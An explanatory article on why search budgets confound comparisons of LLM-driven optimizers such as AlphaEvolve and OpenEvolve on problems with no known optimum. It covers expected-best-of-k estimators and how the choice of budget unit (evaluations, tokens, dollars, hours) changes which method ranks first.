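# Search budget as a confound when comparing AI optimizers on tasks with no known optimum

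## Why a final score means little without its budget

Researchers now use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, to search for solutions to optimization problems in mathematics and engineering. The model writes a proposed solution, usually as a computer program, and a separate program called the *evaluator* checks and scores it. Each proposal that reaches the evaluator is a *candidate*. One search may go through a hundred candidates and another through a million. A search's *budget* is the amount of resources it may use, stated in a unit such as evaluations, tokens, dollars or hours.

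Comparisons of AI optimizers often set one system's best score beside another's. Those scores depend on the search budgets as well as the systems, and the budgets can differ enormously. In some cases, nobody outside the company that ran the search knows how large the budget was.

### Tasks with a score but no known optimum

The kissing number is the largest number of unit spheres that can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, the record was 592 until AlphaEvolve, a search system from Google DeepMind, found an arrangement of 593 (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A program can easily verify the arrangement by checking that none of the 175,528 pairs of outer spheres overlap. The arrangement proves a lower bound of 593 on the maximum, but leaves open whether 594 or more spheres could fit.

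A more practical case is scheduling in Google's data centers, where a system called Borg assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory can take no more jobs, even if some of its processors are idle. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve rewrite the small function that ranks the available machines for each incoming job. A simulator scored each candidate function by replaying historical workloads, and the team then tested the winner on recent workloads that the search had not used. The new function had been in service for over a year by the time of Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), and recovered on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. That 0.7% is a gain over the previous function, and nobody knows how much a perfect one would recover.

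Many problems are "easy to evaluate" but "hard to solve", as Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues put it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. When the optimum is unknown, a system's score can only be compared with other systems' scores and with the *best-known value*, the best score published so far. If the optimum were known, each system could be graded on its own, for example as "within 2% of the best possible".

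Sometimes a proof limits how good a solution can be, but the limit may be too loose to help. Romera-Paredes and colleagues worked on cap sets, which are collections of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three vectors sum to zero in arithmetic modulo 3. Mathematicians know the exact size of the largest cap set only up to dimension 6. They also study the capacity, a number that measures how fast the largest cap sets grow with the dimension, and have proved that it is at most 2.756. One construction from the search raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184, which closed less than a thousandth of the remaining gap. With a gap that wide, we can't use the upper bound to judge which of two systems has come close to the true capacity.

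Ties are also hard to interpret when the optimum is unknown. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best-known value in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Novikov and colleagues think many of the matched values are probably optimal, which is plausible, but on any single problem a tie could also mean that AlphaEvolve and the earlier record holders got stuck at the same suboptimal value.

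### How the search works

Most of the systems discussed here run some version of one loop, *LLM-driven evolutionary search*, which some authors call code evolution. The user supplies an evaluator and a starting program. The starting program can be very crude, for instance a function that always returns zero. Then the loop begins:

1. **Prompt.** The software draws one or more earlier programs from a database, usually favouring those with high scores, and places them in a prompt together with instructions for improving them.
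2. **Candidate.** The language model replies with a changed program, either as an edit to a few lines or as a complete rewrite.
3. **Evaluation.** The evaluator runs the new program and scores the result. Programs that crash, run too long or produce invalid output typically drop out here.
4. **Selection.** The new program enters the database with its score, and the score affects how likely the program is to serve as material for later prompts.
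5. **Next prompt.** The software draws again from the enlarged database.

Always building on the single best program would tend to trap the search in one family of ideas. Many systems therefore keep several separate populations, or islands. FunSearch, built by Romera-Paredes and colleagues, periodically wipes the worse half of its islands and refills each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island.

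A candidate can also be a search program itself. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, mostly used AlphaEvolve this way. Each candidate had a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far, and could try millions of constructions in that time. So one slow, expensive call to the language model set off a large amount of cheap computing, which a count of candidates would leave out.

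When the optimum is unknown, there is no point at which the search is known to be finished. It stops when the money or time runs out, or when somebody decides that the score is good enough to publish. The user can take out the best program at any moment, and the final score is the best score found by then.

Four systems come up repeatedly in what follows:

- **FunSearch**, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, evolves a single short function in the programming language Python. Its published results took on the order of a million samples from a fast, fairly small model.
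- **AlphaEvolve**, its successor from May 2025, evolves whole files of code with stronger models from Google's Gemini family. Novikov and colleagues say that thousands of samples suffice. The system is closed-source.
- **OpenEvolve** is an open-source implementation of the AlphaEvolve design. Its announcement, *OpenEvolve* (2025), appeared six days after Google DeepMind's.
- **ShinkaEvolve**, from the company Sakana AI, is also open-source, and its developers built it to need fewer evaluations. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, report a record on a circle-packing task after only 150 samples.

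### Runs and anytime curves

A *run* is one independent execution of a search method from its start. Papers often call it a seed, after the number that initializes a program's random choices. Two runs with identical settings can end at different scores because chance affects both the model's replies and which programs are chosen for the prompt. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that for some problems they ran several experiments to get the best reported result. That is a sensible way to look for a record, but the search budget for the record is then the total for all the runs, including those that found nothing.

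The *best-so-far score* is the best score that any candidate in a run has reached by a given point, so it never gets worse. Plotting it against the budget used gives the *anytime curve*, so called because it shows the score the user would have had after stopping at any time.

The OpenEvolve announcement contains enough numbers to sketch one. The task was to place 26 circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. These are the scores at four points of the search:

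| Point in the search | Sum of radii (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Starting program | 1.87 |
| Generation 10 | 2.18 |
| Generation 100 | 2.32 |
| End of the search | 2.634 |

A run of ten generations would have scored 2.18, and one ten times as long would have scored 2.32. All of these are valid scores for OpenEvolve on this task, so it has no single score unless a budget is specified. Comparing two systems also requires a stated budget, because their anytime curves can cross, which reverses the ranking as the budget grows.

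Some papers plot an optimizer's progress over its compute budget. Novikov and colleagues did this for AlphaEvolve and for versions of it with one component removed, including one that gave the model the same initial program every time instead of building on earlier results. They used three runs per setting, and the full system performed best. However, the horizontal axis shows the fraction of the budget used, from 0% to 100%, and the total is unstated. Readers can therefore compare the versions with one another, but they can't compare these curves with another system's at equal compute. Researchers who benchmark classical optimizers have long recorded progress in absolute units, for example with the platform COCO.

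### Budget as a confound

*Confound* (Hopkins, 2019) says that researchers call a result confounded when it has two or more explanations, usually because the study could not control some extraneous variable. Reisberg's *Dealing with confounds* gives an example from psychology. Participants in a memory experiment recognize words better than nonsense strings, but they saw the words later in the session, after some practice. Words may be easier to recognize, or practice alone could have produced the same data, and the experiment can't separate these explanations however large the difference in scores.

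Suppose system A reaches a higher score than system B, but A used 50,000 evaluations and B used 1,000. A may have the better method. Or A may have scored higher only because it had fifty times as many chances to find a good solution, and B would have matched or beaten it with the same number. The difference in final scores combines the effects of method and budget. To separate them, an evaluator has to run both systems on the same budget, or at least know what A had scored after 1,000 evaluations.

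Unequal budgets favor the optimizer that gets more evaluations. If B had beaten A with 1,000 evaluations to A's 50,000, its win would be more impressive because A had more tries. That holds only if both counts use the same unit and each evaluation takes roughly the same resources. The win also wouldn't show which optimizer would lead if both had 50,000 evaluations.

Georgiev and colleagues show fairly directly that resources can change results while the method stays fixed. They ran AlphaEvolve on one problem from mathematical analysis with different numbers of parallel threads, from 100 experiments with 2 threads each to 10 experiments with 20 threads each. The results were noisy, but the 20-thread runs passed the best-known value much sooner. They also made many more calls to the language model per hour. If the 2-thread and 20-thread runs had been presented as different products, a reader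 comparing their scores after the same number of hours would naturally, but wrongly, conclude that one product had the better search method.

One paper can contain both controlled and confounded comparisons. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces another open-source system of this family and tests it on nine problems against AlphaEvolve, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. With matched configurations and budgets, CodeEvolve beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five, but the AlphaEvolve scores were ones its developers had published from their own searches. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), which used a budget of $20 per problem, calls AlphaEvolve's budget "unknown but likely much higher" and leaves AlphaEvolve's scores out of its rankings. CodeEvolve's result against OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve is therefore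 decent evidence about the methods, at least at the budget tested. Its result against AlphaEvolve is much harder to interpret, because on the four problems where CodeEvolve fell short, its search method may be worse or AlphaEvolve may just have searched for longer.

CodeEvolve had little choice but to compare its results with AlphaEvolve's published scores, because AlphaEvolve's code is closed. Those scores are a useful reference point, but they don't establish which method is better.

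### Who needs a fair comparison

The most ordinary case is an engineer with a problem and a fixed amount to spend. Google has sold general access to AlphaEvolve through its cloud service since July 2026, according to a post by Google's Anant Nawalgaria, while OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve are free to download, apart from the cost of the language models. An engineer with $50 wants to know which optimizer gives the best result for $50. A record set with an undisclosed budget doesn't help much with that choice, and neither does a ranking made at a thousandth of the engineer's budget.

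A paper on AI search often makes two claims. The first is that the search found something new, which can be checked without knowing the budget. The 593 spheres fit however much the search cost. The second is that the search method improves on earlier ones, and judging this requires the budget. As Gideoni and colleagues point out, a discovery does not by itself establish that the method behind it performs well. A simpler method with the same resources might have found the same thing, and nobody can know without trying one.

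Other people want to know what a system could do with more resources than anyone has yet given it. They include companies deciding whether to pay for a search ten times as long and anyone trying to forecast what AI systems will be able to discover. The final score is close to useless to them without the curve that led to it, because a score of 2.32 that is still climbing suggests more room for improvement than one that hasn't changed for ninety generations.

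Even with the curve, extrapolation is risky. OpenEvolve gained about 0.14 between generations 10 and 100, less than half its gain in the first ten, so a forecaster might reasonably have expected little more. It then gained another 0.31 when the evolved program began to call a standard numerical optimizer. Its developer had helped by changing several settings for the second phase and rewriting the model's instructions to suggest optimization techniques.

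## How the best score grows with the number of tries

A method's best score rises with more tries, even if the method doesn't use the results of earlier ones. Probability theory gives the size of this effect when the tries are independent, meaning that no try affects another. With a language model, *independent sampling* means asking for many candidates without showing the model any earlier results, then keeping the best one.

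### The chance of reaching a target

Suppose each try has a probability p of reaching some target score. It misses with probability 1 − p, and all n tries miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a method has a 1% chance of reaching the target on each independent try, its chance of reaching it at least once is about 10% after ten tries, 63% after a hundred and 95% after three hundred. A rival method with a 5% chance per try has about a 40% chance of reaching the target in ten tries. If one team gives the first method three hundred tries and another gives the rival ten, then more often than not only the worse method will reach the target.

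### The expected best score

On most optimization tasks a candidate gets a graded score, and the same argument works for every threshold x. Let F(x) be the probability that a single try scores x or less. The best of n tries scores x or less only if all n do, which has probability F(x)^n. If F(x) is between 0 and 1, this probability falls as n grows, so the best score becomes more likely to exceed x. The *expected best* is the average best score over many repetitions of the n tries.

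Rolling more dice raises the expected best score without improving any die. The expected score is 3.5 for one die, about 4.47 for the best of two, and about 5.82 for the best of ten. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) includes a short proof that the expected best of two or more independent tries exceeds the expected score of a single try if and only if the scores vary.

*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2018) found this effect in many published results on neural networks, whose scores vary from one training run to the next. Most papers reported only the best network and usually omitted how many had been trained, which favored teams that had the resources for more runs.

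### Two systems that trade places

When scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of n tries is the mean plus the standard deviation times a constant that depends only on n. Bajgar and colleagues also give this formula. In an imaginary comparison, system A's scores have mean 60 and standard deviation 5, and system B's have mean 50 and standard deviation 12.

| Tries | Constant | Expected best, A | Expected best, B |
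|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 67.7 | 68.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 72.5 | 80.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 76.2 | 88.9 |

Which optimizer scores higher depends on the number of tries. A leads for the first eight, though by the eighth its lead is only a few hundredths of a point, and B overtakes it at the ninth. With one try each, A beats B nearly four times out of five, but with a hundred tries each, B's best score is seven or eight points higher on average.

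A's expected best score rises by almost five points between ten tries and a hundred, with no change in the method. Each tenfold increase in tries adds less than the one before: 1.54 standard deviations from one try to ten, 0.97 from ten to a hundred, and 0.73 from a hundred to a thousand. A's standard deviation is small, so it gains little from each step and would need about 20,000 tries to match what B reaches in a hundred.

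At a large budget, the best score depends on how often a method produces something exceptional. B scores above 80 about once in 160 tries, and A about once in 32,000. B's many poor candidates don't lower its best score, because the search discards them.

The standard deviation is only a rough guide to how much the best score grows with more tries. Suppose system C scores 54 nine times out of ten and 14 the rest of the time. Its mean is 50 and its standard deviation is 12, the same as B's, but its best score will never pass 54 however many tries it gets. More tries can raise the best score only if the distribution has an upper tail of rare high scores, and C's rare scores are all low.

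Such crossings also happen with real methods. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) compared two programs that sort sentences into five classes by sentiment, one using logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and the other using a convolutional neural network. The team made 50 tries per method, each time training a model with randomly chosen settings. Logistic regression had the higher expected best accuracy for budgets of up to about 10 tries, and the neural network had the higher expected best accuracy for larger budgets.

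In a second comparison, they measured the budget in time and found that the best of three ways of representing words changed with the budget. Below two hours, the best was the one that needed the least computation. Between roughly six hours and a day, it was a larger pretrained representation with its parameters held fixed, and at ten days it was the same representation with its parameters retrained. An earlier paper had recommended holding the parameters fixed, but this was best only for some budgets.

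Researchers can also use such a curve to estimate how many tries a given score usually takes. The neural network needed about 16 tries for an expected best accuracy of 0.395. Dodge and colleagues used this method to estimate budgets that other papers had left out, and put one of them at about 18 days on a graphics processor. These estimates assume that the original researchers searched in a similar way, which they may not have done.

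### Estimating the expected best from a log

Nobody knows F for a real system, but a researcher may have a log of results. From here on, n is the number of results in the log and k is the number of tries for which we want the expected best score, with k no larger than n. A team with 100 results and a team with 20 can then both report the expected best score from 10 tries, which makes their scores comparable.

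The two common estimators both sort the results from lowest to highest and take a weighted average, in which the weight of the i-th result is the chance that it would be the best of k draws from the log. They differ in whether the same result can be drawn more than once.

The first estimator draws with replacement, so it may. All k draws fall among the i lowest results with probability (i/n)^k. Subtracting the cases in which they all fall among the i − 1 lowest leaves the weight of the i-th result:

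(i/n)^k − ((i − 1)/n)^k

Dodge and colleagues brought this estimator into wide use in machine learning with *Show Your Work* (2019), although Bajgar and colleagues had published the same formula a year earlier. Anyone implementing it should be careful with the equation printed in *Show Your Work*. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) restates the derivation because of inaccuracies there, and specifies that the input should be the score of each individual try, not the best score so far.

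The second estimator draws without replacement. It considers every subset of k different results and averages their maxima. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. The i-th result is the best of a subset when the other k − 1 members all come from the i − 1 results below it, so its weight is

C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

for i from k upwards, and zero for lower results. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, derived this version and proved that it is unbiased: over many repeated experiments, its average equals the true expected best. They also proved that drawing with replacement gives an estimate that is too low on average, for any k above 1, unless the scores don't vary. The reason is that some draws are wasted on results already drawn.

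The binomial coefficients become enormous for large logs, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an equivalent form in which most of the factors cancel before they are computed.

When scores are only pass or fail, the subset estimator estimates the chance of at least one success in k tries, which language-model researchers call pass@k. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula as 1 − C(n − m, k)/C(n, k), where m is the number of successes among the n logged results. With 3 successes among 100 results, the estimated chance of at least one success in ten tries is 27%.

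### A log of five results

Suppose a log holds five scores: 40, 50, 55, 60 and 80. The estimators give these values for the expected best of k tries:

| k | With replacement | Over subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.0 | 57.0 |
| 2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| 3 | 68.3 | 71.5 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| 5 | 73.0 | 80.0 |

For k = 2 there are ten possible pairs. The 80 is the best score in four of them, the 60 in three, the 55 in two and the 50 in one, so the average best score is 66. For k = 5 the only subset is the whole log, so the average is 80. If the top try had scored 65 instead, the estimate would have been 65. With only one subset, the calculation can't show whether 80 is typical of five tries or a fluke.

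Collecting more results doesn't necessarily reduce this noise if k grows with them. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the best of a hundred normal scores a standard deviation of about 0.43 times that of a single score, or about five points for system B. A researcher who makes exactly a hundred tries and reports the maximum has only one draw from a distribution that wide.

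The same caution applies to *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), which logged 40 runs of each LLM-driven search strategy and used the subset estimator to show that rankings can change with the number of runs. Its figures for one run are averages over 40 results, while each figure for 40 runs is a single observed maximum.

Drawing with replacement gives 73 at k = 5 because five draws miss the 80 about a third of the time. The estimate is therefore too low on average, but it varies less. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, tested how this affects comparisons. They made 100 tries with each of two text classifiers, repeatedly drew smaller logs of 15 to 30 results, and estimated the expected best at k = n. The subset estimator led to the wrong choice of classifier more often than drawing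 with replacement, which they recommend.

But bias can also reverse the ranking of two methods. In simulations by Tang and colleagues with logs of 25 results, drawing with replacement put the weaker method ahead, on average, for every k from 20 to 25. In both experiments, the problem arose when k was close to n, the number of results in the log. In the 2021 paper, the estimated curves were very similar with a log of 100 results. Collecting several times as many results as the largest k of interest seems more useful than arguing over the estimator.

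The number of logged results needed to estimate the best score in k tries depends on how much uncertainty one can accept. The usual shortcut for estimating that uncertainty is the bootstrap, which draws many artificial logs from the real one and measures how much the estimate varies. It works badly for a maximum, since no artificial log can contain a score better than the best real one. Tang and colleagues found that with 50 results, bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time by k = 20.

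Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, built confidence intervals that do achieve their stated coverage. They compute upper and lower limits on F from the log, then raise both to the power k to get limits on the distribution of the best of k. In one of their examples, estimates from a log of 25 results per method had one classifier overtaking another after 13 or 20 tries, depending on the estimator. Estimates from a second log of the same size had it never overtaking the other. The new intervals showed what the point estimates could not, that neither log was large enough to determine whether it would.

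A valid confidence interval for the best score requires many more results than the number of tries it describes. For one language model, Lourie and colleagues needed about 6.25 results per try to get a meaningful upper limit at 80% confidence, which would mean 250 results for a statement about the best of 40. They also recommend the median best over the expected best, because a rare enormous score can distort an average. The median is also easy to interpret, since half of all searches with k tries do better than it.

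### Where the independent model fails

Unlike the normal distribution, most real scores have an upper limit. If system B's scores were percentages, the formula would predict an impossible expected best of more than 100 after 100,000 tries. The curve has to flatten near a limit, so two systems that differ widely at moderate budgets can end up almost tied. The best possible score may also be so improbable that no realistic budget reaches it.

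A flat curve doesn't prove that a limit is near, though. Both estimators are weighted averages of the logged scores, so neither can exceed the highest one. As k grows, the curve levels off towards that score, even if another hundred tries would easily have beaten it. For this reason, Dodge and colleagues made no claims in 2019 about budgets larger than the one they had logged.

Within the limits, tails can have almost any shape. System D, for example, scores 86 once in ten tries and 46 otherwise, which gives it the same mean and standard deviation as B and C. After a hundred tries its expected best is 86, well above B's 80.1, but it can't rise further, and B overtakes it after several hundred tries. Real scores can cluster in this way too. *Don't gamble, GAMBLe* (Ellis and Castro, 2026) describes final scores on a packing problem that clustered at 44 and 72, so that no run actually scored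 the mean of 58. Fitting a normal curve to a few early results to predict the expected best of 10,000 would be little better than guessing. If the evaluator is noisy, some of the rise in the best score also comes from lucky scoring rather than better solutions.

The last difficulty matters most for LLM-driven evolutionary search, where tries are not independent because each prompt contains earlier programs. Ellis and Castro treat independent sampling as the limiting case in which the prompt ignores the history, so more tries help only by giving more chances. When the prompt does include the history, the distribution of scores can change at every step, so we can't get the distribution of the best score by raising a single F to a power.

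They also prove that the best score so far is not enough to predict what such a search will do next. For example, two runs that start at the same score can both stand at 70 after two steps, even though one improved only at its first step and the other only at its second. Their databases differ, so the next prompts can differ, and so can the chance that the next candidate beats 70. The proof needs three conditions: histories with the same best score can lead to different prompts, different prompts change what the model tends to write, and those changes show up in the evaluator's scores above the current best. If the prompt depended only on the best score so far, that score would again be enough, although the chance of improvement would still change as the score rose.

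With independent tries, by contrast, the best score so far determines the chance that the next try improves on it, which is the probability that a new draw from F is higher. If ties are impossible, the n-th try is equally likely to hold any rank among the first n, so it sets a new record with probability 1/n. A hundred independent tries therefore set about five records on average, counting the first try, whatever the distribution of scores. A search that sets thirty records in a hundred tries is almost certainly using the results of earlier tries. Its final score may still be no higher, because thirty small improvements can add up to less than five large ones. A search that keeps rewriting a poor program, for example, can do worse than one that starts afresh each time.

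The formulas still work for history-dependent search if each "try" is a whole run. Runs that start from the same program with the same settings, and share nothing afterwards, are independent draws from a distribution of final scores, even if the steps within each run depend on one another. This is why Oved and colleagues could use the subset estimator. The result applies only to runs of the same length as those in the log, so the expected best of ten 100-step runs can't be used to estimate the score of one 1,000-step run. The runs are also no longer independent if a developer reads the output of the first and rewrites the prompt before the second.

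## Choosing what to count as budget

To give two optimizers the same budget, a researcher has to choose a unit. The usual choices are evaluations, model proposals, tokens, dollars, processor or GPU hours, and elapsed time. Budgets that are equal in one unit can differ a hundredfold in another, so which method wins can depend on the unit.

### One comparison in five units

Suppose three methods use the same language model. The provider charges $2 per million tokens the model reads (input) and $10 per million it writes (output). A token is a piece of text about as long as a short word. All three reach the same target score, and scoring a candidate costs almost nothing.

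- **Parallel sampling** asks for 400 independent candidates, 40 at a time. Each call reads 1,000 tokens, writes 5,000 and takes a minute.
- **Sequential refinement** asks for 100 candidates, one after another. Each prompt contains earlier programs, so a call reads 30,000 tokens. It also writes 5,000 and takes a minute.
- **A compound system** takes 40 steps. In each step the model plans, drafts, criticizes and revises over eight successive calls before it submits one candidate. Each call reads 6,000 tokens, writes 3,000 and takes half a minute.

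| Unit | Parallel sampling | Sequential refinement | Compound system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 400 | 100 | 40 |
| Model calls | 400 | 100 | 320 |
| Tokens | 2.4 million | 3.5 million | 2.9 million |
| Dollars | 20.80 | 11.00 | 13.44 |
| Elapsed minutes | 10 | 100 | 160 |

The compound system needs the fewest evaluations, sequential refinement the fewest calls and dollars, and parallel sampling the fewest tokens and minutes. Each developer could therefore publish an accurate chart that ranks their own method first by choosing which of these to count as budget.

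### Evaluations

Researchers who benchmark classical optimizers usually count evaluations. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) give the standard argument for this in *COCO*. Processor time depends on the programming language, the coding style and the machine, which are hard to control. An evaluation count doesn't change if the experiment is repeated on a faster computer. COCO includes a short timing test as a rough guide to an algorithm's own computing time, but it measures performance in evaluations.

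Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, had already criticized timing contests on broader grounds. He thought differences between machines were the smallest problem, because researchers can use identical machines or adjust for speed. Differences in coding skill, tuning and effort are harder to remove. Researchers often have to compare a new method with commercial code that developers have refined for decades, partly in secret. Hooker repeats a suggestion that interior point methods, a way of solving linear programs, might have seemed too unpromising to pursue if they had arrived a couple of years later, after the rival simplex codes had improved.

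Hooker's alternative was to run controlled experiments and measure only what the theory under test predicts. If the theory is that a rule makes a search tree smaller, the experimenter should count the nodes and ignore the running time. For LLM-driven search, this means changing only the search rule and counting candidates.

One objection to counting nodes is that a method may do more work per node to get a smaller tree. Hooker raises this objection and answers that researchers should then model and measure both the number of nodes and the work per node. Hansen and colleagues make a similar concession, saying that where an algorithm's internal computation dominates, researchers can usually adjust the evaluation counts afterwards.

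With language models, proposing a candidate usually takes longer than evaluating it. In circle packing, for example, a model may take a minute to write a program whose output the evaluator can check in a fraction of a second. A classical optimizer typically needs only a little arithmetic to propose a new point, which the evaluator may then test with a long simulation.

A simple formula shows when the evaluation count is enough. If a method makes N evaluations, and each candidate costs p to propose and s to score, the total cost is

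N × (p + s)

When s is much larger than p, the ratio of two methods' costs is close to the ratio of their evaluation counts. When s is close to zero, the two ratios can differ widely, because p may differ between the methods. In the imaginary comparison, the compound system spends about 34 cents on proposing each candidate and sequential refinement spends 11. Sequential refinement is cheaper overall when s is below about four cents, and the compound system is cheaper above that. When s is one dollar, the totals are $53 for the compound system, $111 for sequential refinement and $421 for parallel sampling.

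Counting evaluations therefore favors methods that do a lot of computation before each submission. It is the right choice when scoring takes most of the time or money, as with long simulations or laboratory tests. A developer can also game the count by having a second model reject weak drafts before they reach the evaluator, or by having each candidate run its own search. In the mathematical work by Georgiev and colleagues, one candidate could try millions of constructions. A fair protocol limits each candidate's computing time and counts candidates that crash.

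### Model proposals and steps

A count of proposals includes every candidate the model submits, even programs that fail before they are scored. It suits experiments that compare search rules using one model and prompts of similar length. Across different models, it favors large, slow ones that reason at length before answering.

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) reports prices that show how much the cost of a proposal can vary between models. The benchmark contains 40 problems from the AtCoder Heuristic Contests, Japanese programming contests on optimization problems whose true optimum can't be found in practice. It scores AI systems on the contests' own performance scale, which mostly runs from 0 to 3,500, with human entrants averaging 1,260. In a test where each model essentially submitted one solution, OpenAI's o3-high averaged 1,044 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini averaged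 769. One response cost about 51 cents from o3-high and half a cent from GPT-4.1 mini, so giving both models the same number of proposals meant spending about a hundred times as much on o3-high.

"Steps" and "iterations" are less informative still. Ellis and Castro gave each run 60 iterations, using candidate generators that ranged from single models to ensembles that adapt during the run. They point out that one iteration of a compound generator can take several coordinated model calls, so 60 iterations may mean 60 calls or several times that. A paper that states its budget in steps should also state the number of calls per step.

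### Tokens

Token counts track computation more closely, since they grow with long prompts and with the reasoning that many models write before their final answer. They are a good unit for comparing methods that use the same model, and unlike dollars, they don't change when the provider changes its prices.

Token counts are a less reliable basis for comparing different models, because a large model does more computing per token than a small one, and models divide the same text into tokens differently. Even with one model, a single total doesn't show how many tokens were input and how many were output. Parallel sampling used the fewest tokens in the hypothetical comparison but cost the most, because most of its tokens were output, which is more expensive.

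A team can make its token count look small by leaving out hidden reasoning, failed calls, or calls to an auxiliary model that criticizes drafts. It can also shift work to the evaluator, which uses no tokens. Reporting input and output tokens separately for each model prevents most of this, but a team could still shift work to the evaluator.

### Dollars

A budget in dollars combines the costs of different models and machines in one figure, and it is what an engineer with a fixed amount to spend cares about. Gideoni and colleagues, for example, set a budget of $20 per problem. Counting dollars favors methods that work with cheap models, and it also favors teams with discounts or free credits.

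Dollar figures also become outdated when prices change. If every price falls by 90%, the methods' ranking by cost stays the same, but $20 buys ten times as much search, so a new $20 result isn't comparable with an old one. Uneven price changes can also alter the ranking, even if the methods stay the same. If the price of output in the imaginary comparison falls from $10 to $3 per million tokens and the price of input stays at $2, the compound system costs $6.72, parallel sampling $6.80 and sequential refinement $7.50. Sequential refinement goes from cheapest to most expensive.

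It also matters which expenses the budget includes. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an environment in which AI agents try to improve other AI systems, allows $500 per run for platform services such as training, data generation and evaluation. It records the cost of every call to these services, and the agent can check its remaining balance. Comparing this budget with another study's $500 requires knowing whether both include the agent's own model calls. In a further experiment with $1,000 per run, three of the four tested combinations of agent and benchmark improved.

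### Two budgets for the same Erdős problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) provides an unusually clear example of a dollar budget and of how easily one can go wrong. The benchmark, from the research organization Epoch AI, consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized and that nobody had settled by August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs, so each conjecture is scored pass or fail.

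In the official run, each of five models got one attempt per conjecture and had to stop at $300 or 72 hours of working time, whichever came first. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other four models settled none. Separately, the team gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different agent setups.

| GPT-6 Astra | Official run | All attempts together |
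|---|---|---|
| Attempts per conjecture | 1 | Varied |
| Limit per attempt | $300 and 72 hours | Varied, often larger |
| Total cost | About $20,000 | Over $220,000 |
| Conjectures settled | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 |

Spending eleven times as much produced three more solutions. Most of the remaining conjectures got between two and five attempts, 172 in total, and none succeeded. Comparing Astra's five solutions with the other models' zero would be confounded by budget, because the other models' results come from one attempt at $300.

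Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) keeps the two sets of results in separate tables and repeats that only the official run counts as a score. The benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), adds a separate category for solutions from outside Epoch. People and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026, but that total is weak evidence of what a model can do for $300.

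In the official run, the team calculated Astra's costs at the prices of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Because Adamczewski and Bloom had kept the token counts, they could recompute every cost. They then removed one success, a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405.

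The correction can't remove the effect that the wrong budget display may have had on Astra's work. When Astra had actually spent $300, the display it could see while working showed about $140 left, and it might have paced itself differently with the true figure. The $20,000 total also seems to count only the first $300 of each attempt, since 65 failed attempts at $545 or more each come to at least $35,000.

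The two successes that counted cost $218 and $247. If we ignore any change in Astra's pacing, the same run would have scored zero with a $200 limit and three with a $450 limit. Chance also matters. Astra settled problem 74 in all six attempts, at costs from $47 to $271, and a $100 limit would have allowed two of them.

### Processor and GPU hours

A processor hour is one processor working for one hour, and a GPU hour is the same for a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most large AI models. These units make sense when a team runs both the model and the evaluator on its own hardware. They favor optimizers that run on newer chips or have better-optimized code, and the advantage from code raises Hooker's worry about coding skill again. Because chips differ in speed, a figure such as "100 GPU hours" means little unless the paper also names the chip.

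When the model runs on a provider's machines, the user can't see how many GPU hours it takes. A team that counts only the time on its own processors leaves out the model's computation, which may be the largest part of the total. At least one comparison of AI agents with classical optimizers excludes the model's inference time. All of the units in this section normally exclude the computation used to train the model.

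Reserved GPU hours also differ from the hours a GPU spends computing. Meng and colleagues point out that a GPU set aside for an agent sits idle while the agent reasons. An agent that reasons slowly therefore uses up a budget of reserved hours, but would use very little of it if only computing time counted.

The score can depend on the machine as well as the budget. In the AtCoder contests, a submitted program typically has 2 to 10 seconds of processor time per test case. Many good solutions keep improving their answer until the time runs out, so the same program can score higher on a faster processor. Imajuku and colleagues therefore ran all their tests on one type of rented machine, chosen to match the contest's own.

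### Elapsed time

Elapsed time, or wall-clock time, is how long the user waits. It is the right unit when there is a deadline, and it favors fast models and methods that run work in parallel. Anyone who can pay for more parallel workers can improve a result without using more elapsed time.

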